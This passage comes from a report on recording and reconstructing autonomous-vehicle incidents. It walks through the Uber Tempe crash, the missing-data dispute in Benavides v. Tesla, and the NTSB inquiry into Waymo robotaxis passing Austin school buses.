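That recalculation works only if the inputs are exact. Alpamayo's action component starts from random noise and refines it into a path, so the recorder must also save the noise or the seed used to generate it. Compressed video may not be exact enough, since small changes to an image can alter the model's actions. Uncompressed images from eight two-megapixel cameras at ten frames a second would take roughly 240 megabytes a second, so a recorder could keep them only for the few seconds around a trigger. The recorder should also save the original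 path, so that an investigator can tell that the replay has failed if the recalculated path doesn't match.

Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because options and scores can reveal how a planner works. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that sharing this data is against developers' interests, and that the Pentagon has failed to overcome their resistance before. They want recording written into a system's formal requirements before the developer builds it. They also warn that an enemy might partly reverse-engineer the system by reading the data, or corrupt its future training by altering the data. A possible compromise is for developers to hand over the data in an agreed format, with a sealed copy of the software for replays. Testers could then see the scores and rerun a decision, but not inspect the code that calculated the scores.

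The white-box record also depends on the software under suspicion. If the autonomy engine freezes, its log may stop when it is most needed. A coding error could make the log wrong, for example by saving the score for a swerve before a later step adds a penalty. A recorder can avoid some of these errors by copying the messages that pass between parts of the software. In UxAS, the software that the TACE team adopted, any service can subscribe to a type of message, according to Lutz and colleagues. A recorder on its own processor could subscribe too and store the messages that the other services received. It would still miss anything that happened inside a single service, and it would copy any errors in the messages, such as a position that placed the van in the wrong lane.

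## Reconstructing an incident from the record

A vehicle's own log can be wrong or incomplete, so investigators check it against other recordings and against evidence from outside the vehicle. The work has seven steps:

1. Secure the data. Investigators take custody of the vehicle's computers and copy the memory before anyone switches them on, because a computer that starts normally may update its software or delete old files.
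2. Confirm that the data are complete. Gaps in the message numbers, logged sensor faults and receipts for missing files are all warning signs.
3. Align the clocks. An event that every device recorded, such as the impact, gives them a common zero.
4. Build a timeline of what the vehicle sensed, how its software interpreted the data, and what the vehicle did.
5. Compare the timeline with outside evidence, such as phone records, other people's cameras and tests at the site.
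6. List the rival causes and work out what each would have left in the record.
7. Test the causes by replay, which means running the recorded sensor data through the software again with one factor changed.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

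Uber gave the investigators data from the whole trip and played back the sensor recordings for them. Volvo's control modules had saved 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact. The investigators compared the two sets of data on the car's motion and found them consistent.

| Seconds from impact | Speed | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5.6 | 71 km/h | Vehicle | No predicted path; outside the car's path |
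| −5.2 | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| −4.2 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| −3.9 | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| −3.8 to −2.7 | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| −2.6 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
| −2.5 | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| −1.5 | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
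| −1.2 | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| −0.2 | 65 km/h | Bicycle | The delay ends; the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| −0.02 | 63 km/h | | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0.7 | 60 km/h | | The operator brakes |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions. If a person moves 1.5 metres sideways in a second, two positions are enough to show that she is crossing the road, but only if the software links both to the same object. After each change of label, it therefore treated her as stationary or, once it had kept a label for a moment, as travelling along her lane as a car or bicycle normally would.

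According to the NTSB, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The published timeline shows when the labels changed, but not what in the sensor data caused each change.

### Why the car did not brake

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software was meant to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was meant to take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

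Uber's software also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed it to increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If the car could still avoid a collision within these limits after the delay, the software would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the crash less severe.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of each restriction's effect. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began, and was already slowing at about 1 metre per second squared for a planned right turn.

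| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Result |
|---|---|
| As it happened | Impact at 63 km/h |
| No delay, with Uber's original limits | Impact at about 50 km/h |
| No delay, with braking that builds four times as fast | Impact at about 35 km/h |
| Immediate full braking, at the rate police measured on that road | The car stops after about 21 metres |

Removing the delay would not have been enough, because under the original limits the brakes would have reached the permitted maximum only as the car reached the pedestrian. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The last row is for brakes that reach full force instantly, which real brakes cannot do, so the car would probably still have hit her.

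The Volvo also had a factory system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. The car therefore lost this independent check on Uber's software while that software was driving. Uber later changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on rules for which system took priority, so that both could run together.

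### What the operator was doing

A camera facing the operator showed her looking towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five seconds.

She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let her note unusual events. The tablet's log showed no interaction at the time. A streaming company's records showed a television programme playing on her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. The camera footage, unlike the streaming records, is evidence of where she was looking at any particular moment.

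The forward-facing video could have misled the investigators into thinking that even an attentive driver had little time, because the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Four nights later, police repeated the scene under the same street lighting, with an officer in dark clothes holding a bicycle. The officer driving the car could see her from 637 feet (194 metres) away. An ordinary driver would not have seen her from as far, since the test driver was travelling at 5 mph and knew someone would be there. But a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs only about 55 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so the operator could have stopped in time if she had seen the pedestrian about three seconds before impact.

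### Which findings needed the internal logs

| Finding | Main evidence | Did it need logs from inside the driving software? |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes, tyres and headlights had no relevant defect | Inspection of the car | No |
| How fast the car was travelling | Volvo's modules and Uber's vehicle data | No |
| The operator was looking down | Inward-facing camera | No |
| A programme was streaming on her account | Streaming company's records | No |
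| An attentive driver could have seen the pedestrian | Test at the site | No |
| The factory braking was off | Design information from Uber and Volvo | No |
| The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact | Object log | Yes |
| The software kept changing her label and mispredicted her path | Object and prediction logs | Yes |
| The software held back braking for one second | Planning log and design rules | Yes |

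The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. Investigators could have established this without the internal logs. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors, and much of the evidence for those came from company records and interviews.

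Engineers needed the internal logs to decide what to repair, because a late detection and a deliberate delay would have looked the same from outside. The car had already detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, so better sensors would have done little. Uber instead changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

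### Running the crash again

Engineers first run the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software and check that it reproduces the labels and times in the original log. They can then change one factor and run it again. In the Tempe case, they could make the software keep the pedestrian's earlier positions. If the software then braked several seconds earlier, they would know that discarding those positions had delayed the braking.

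The recording becomes less useful as soon as the car does something different. After one second of braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car is 3.5 metres behind where it would otherwise have been, but the recorded images still show the view from its original position. Other road users don't react to the change either. The pedestrian in Tempe looked towards the car about a second before impact. She might have stopped or run if she had seen it braking, but in a replay she keeps walking. A replay can show when the software would first have braked, but engineers need a simulation to estimate whether the car would have missed her, and that requires assumptions about how she would have moved.

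Volvo ran such a simulation for its factory system, with 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and direction. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed. The NTSB gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that when the simulated braking began. This is good evidence that switching the system off made the crash more likely, but 17 out of 20 is not a reliable estimate of its success rate on a real road.

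Uber simulated the crash using the version of its driving software from September 2018, six months after the crash. That version classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. This shows that the new version could handle the scene, but it doesn't show which change made the difference, because Uber had changed several parts of the software by then. To find that out, engineers would have to add the changes to the old version one at a time.

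The same software may behave differently when run twice on the same data. Messages between programs can arrive in a different order when a processor is busy, and calculations that run in parallel can round differently. These differences are usually tiny, but they can matter when an object's label is already switching back and forth, as it did in Tempe. Engineers therefore need to run each version many times.

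For example, suppose the original software crashes in 70% of runs and a modified version in 30%. If each is run once, there is only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) that the original crashes and the modified version does not. There is a 42% chance that both have the same outcome and a 9% chance that only the modified version crashes. The NTSB reports one outcome for Uber's simulation and does not say how many runs it was based on.

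### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

Replay is possible only if someone has kept the data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the two sides disputed for years whether a crucial recording still existed.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, its maker's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and looked away from the road to find it. Ta Nea's *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026) reports that the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

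Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the car's collision snapshot, Tesla's term for data that would show what the cameras had detected. Tesla said it did not have this data. *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation by Thadani and Siddiqui, uses court records and interviews to trace what happened to the data.

The car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers straight after the crash, and Tesla's system confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive but told him the data was corrupted.

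The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that turning on the computer could start automatic processes, including software updates, and put the snapshot at risk.

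In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the police. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' data expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected that this could destroy the evidence. Both sides eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data. Working from a forensic copy, he found key data marked for deletion within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

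Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy" but had not hidden anything. He argued that it had no reason to, because the data helped its case by showing that an attentive driver would have had time to react. The plaintiffs' lawyers thought too much had gone wrong for it to be unintentional, and said that Tesla had the data before the police reached the crash.

Tesla told the court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with an Autopilot engineer's testimony that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally failed to produce the data, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it.

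### What the recovered data showed

The snapshot supported parts of both sides' arguments. It showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet (52 metres) away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet (35 metres), while planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) adds that the car detected it was heading off the drivable area, but neither alerted the driver nor activated its emergency braking.

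A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react at 100 km/h travels 42 metres before braking, so McGee could not have stopped if he had reacted only when the car detected the vehicle. Tesla's argument therefore depends on what he could have seen earlier, including the stop sign and the flashing light. Automatic braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 48 metres, so it might just have stopped the car if it had started immediately and nothing had overridden it.

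Other records were evidence both that McGee was a careless driver and that Tesla's safeguard was too easy to reset. Autopilot warned him when he seemed inattentive and locked him out if he ignored the warnings. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, he was locked out 23 times in the three months he owned the car, including once on the drive that ended in the crash. He could restore Autopilot by putting the car in park and then back into drive.

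In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable (Insurance Journal, *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case*, 2025) and awarded $243 million against the company. A federal judge refused to overturn the verdict in early 2026, and Tesla appealed. In September, the plaintiffs responded that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the appeal court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

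### Who can get the data

Uber gave a federal investigator comprehensive data, whereas the families in Florida had to sue, recover the computers from the police and find a hacker. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. Stronger security protects a record from tampering but also makes outside investigators more dependent on the manufacturer.

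Families suing over a crash can't rely solely on a federal investigation. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though courts may admit its investigators' factual findings. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), a summary of an order in the case, says the judge allowed factual NTSB accident reports about earlier Tesla crashes but excluded the Board's own reports.

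The wreck itself may also be lost, because the insurer may write the car off before anyone has copied its memory. Mike Nelson, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal, advises owners to ask their insurer to hold a wrecked car until they know what happened.

### Waymo and the Austin school buses

An NTSB investigation shows how much a short exchange of messages can add to video. The preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way stopped, then drove past while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

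The remote-assistance record suggests that the robotaxi passed the school bus because of a remote worker's answer. After stopping, the car sent a worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. In the video alone, the software seems to have reversed its decision to stop or lost track of the signals. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the robotaxi moved.

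The NTSB can therefore conclude that the car stopped, asked for help, received a wrong answer and then passed the bus, but it has not yet named a probable cause. Investigators still need to know what the worker could see, how long they had to decide, why the car needed to ask, and whether it would have waited without an answer. A replay in which engineers change only the worker's answer, from "No" to "Yes", could help. The result would be more reliable than in Tempe because the car was standing still, so its view of the bus would stay the same while it waited.

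The incident also makes it harder to tell whether Waymo had fixed an earlier fault. The federal regulator, NHTSA, had opened its own inquiry in October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* lists one report behind that decision, a media account of an incident in Atlanta. Much of the later evidence came from the school district. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions 19 incidents that the district had documented. NHTSA then sent Waymo a formal request, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to help establish the scope of the problem and find similar incidents.

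Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company described cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus and then moved off before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said every affected car already had the new software. The January incident fits this description, but the car moved just after receiving an answer from a human. An update that corrected only the driving software's own judgement might not have prevented it.

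More incidents followed. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the Safety Board added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked on 9 November 2026, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a school bus illegally without being cited.

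To judge the update, investigators need to separate incidents in which a remote worker gave a wrong answer from those in which the software acted alone. Waymo's assistance records should let them do this, but a count of buses passed does not. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the Safety Board's final report to take 12 to 24 months.
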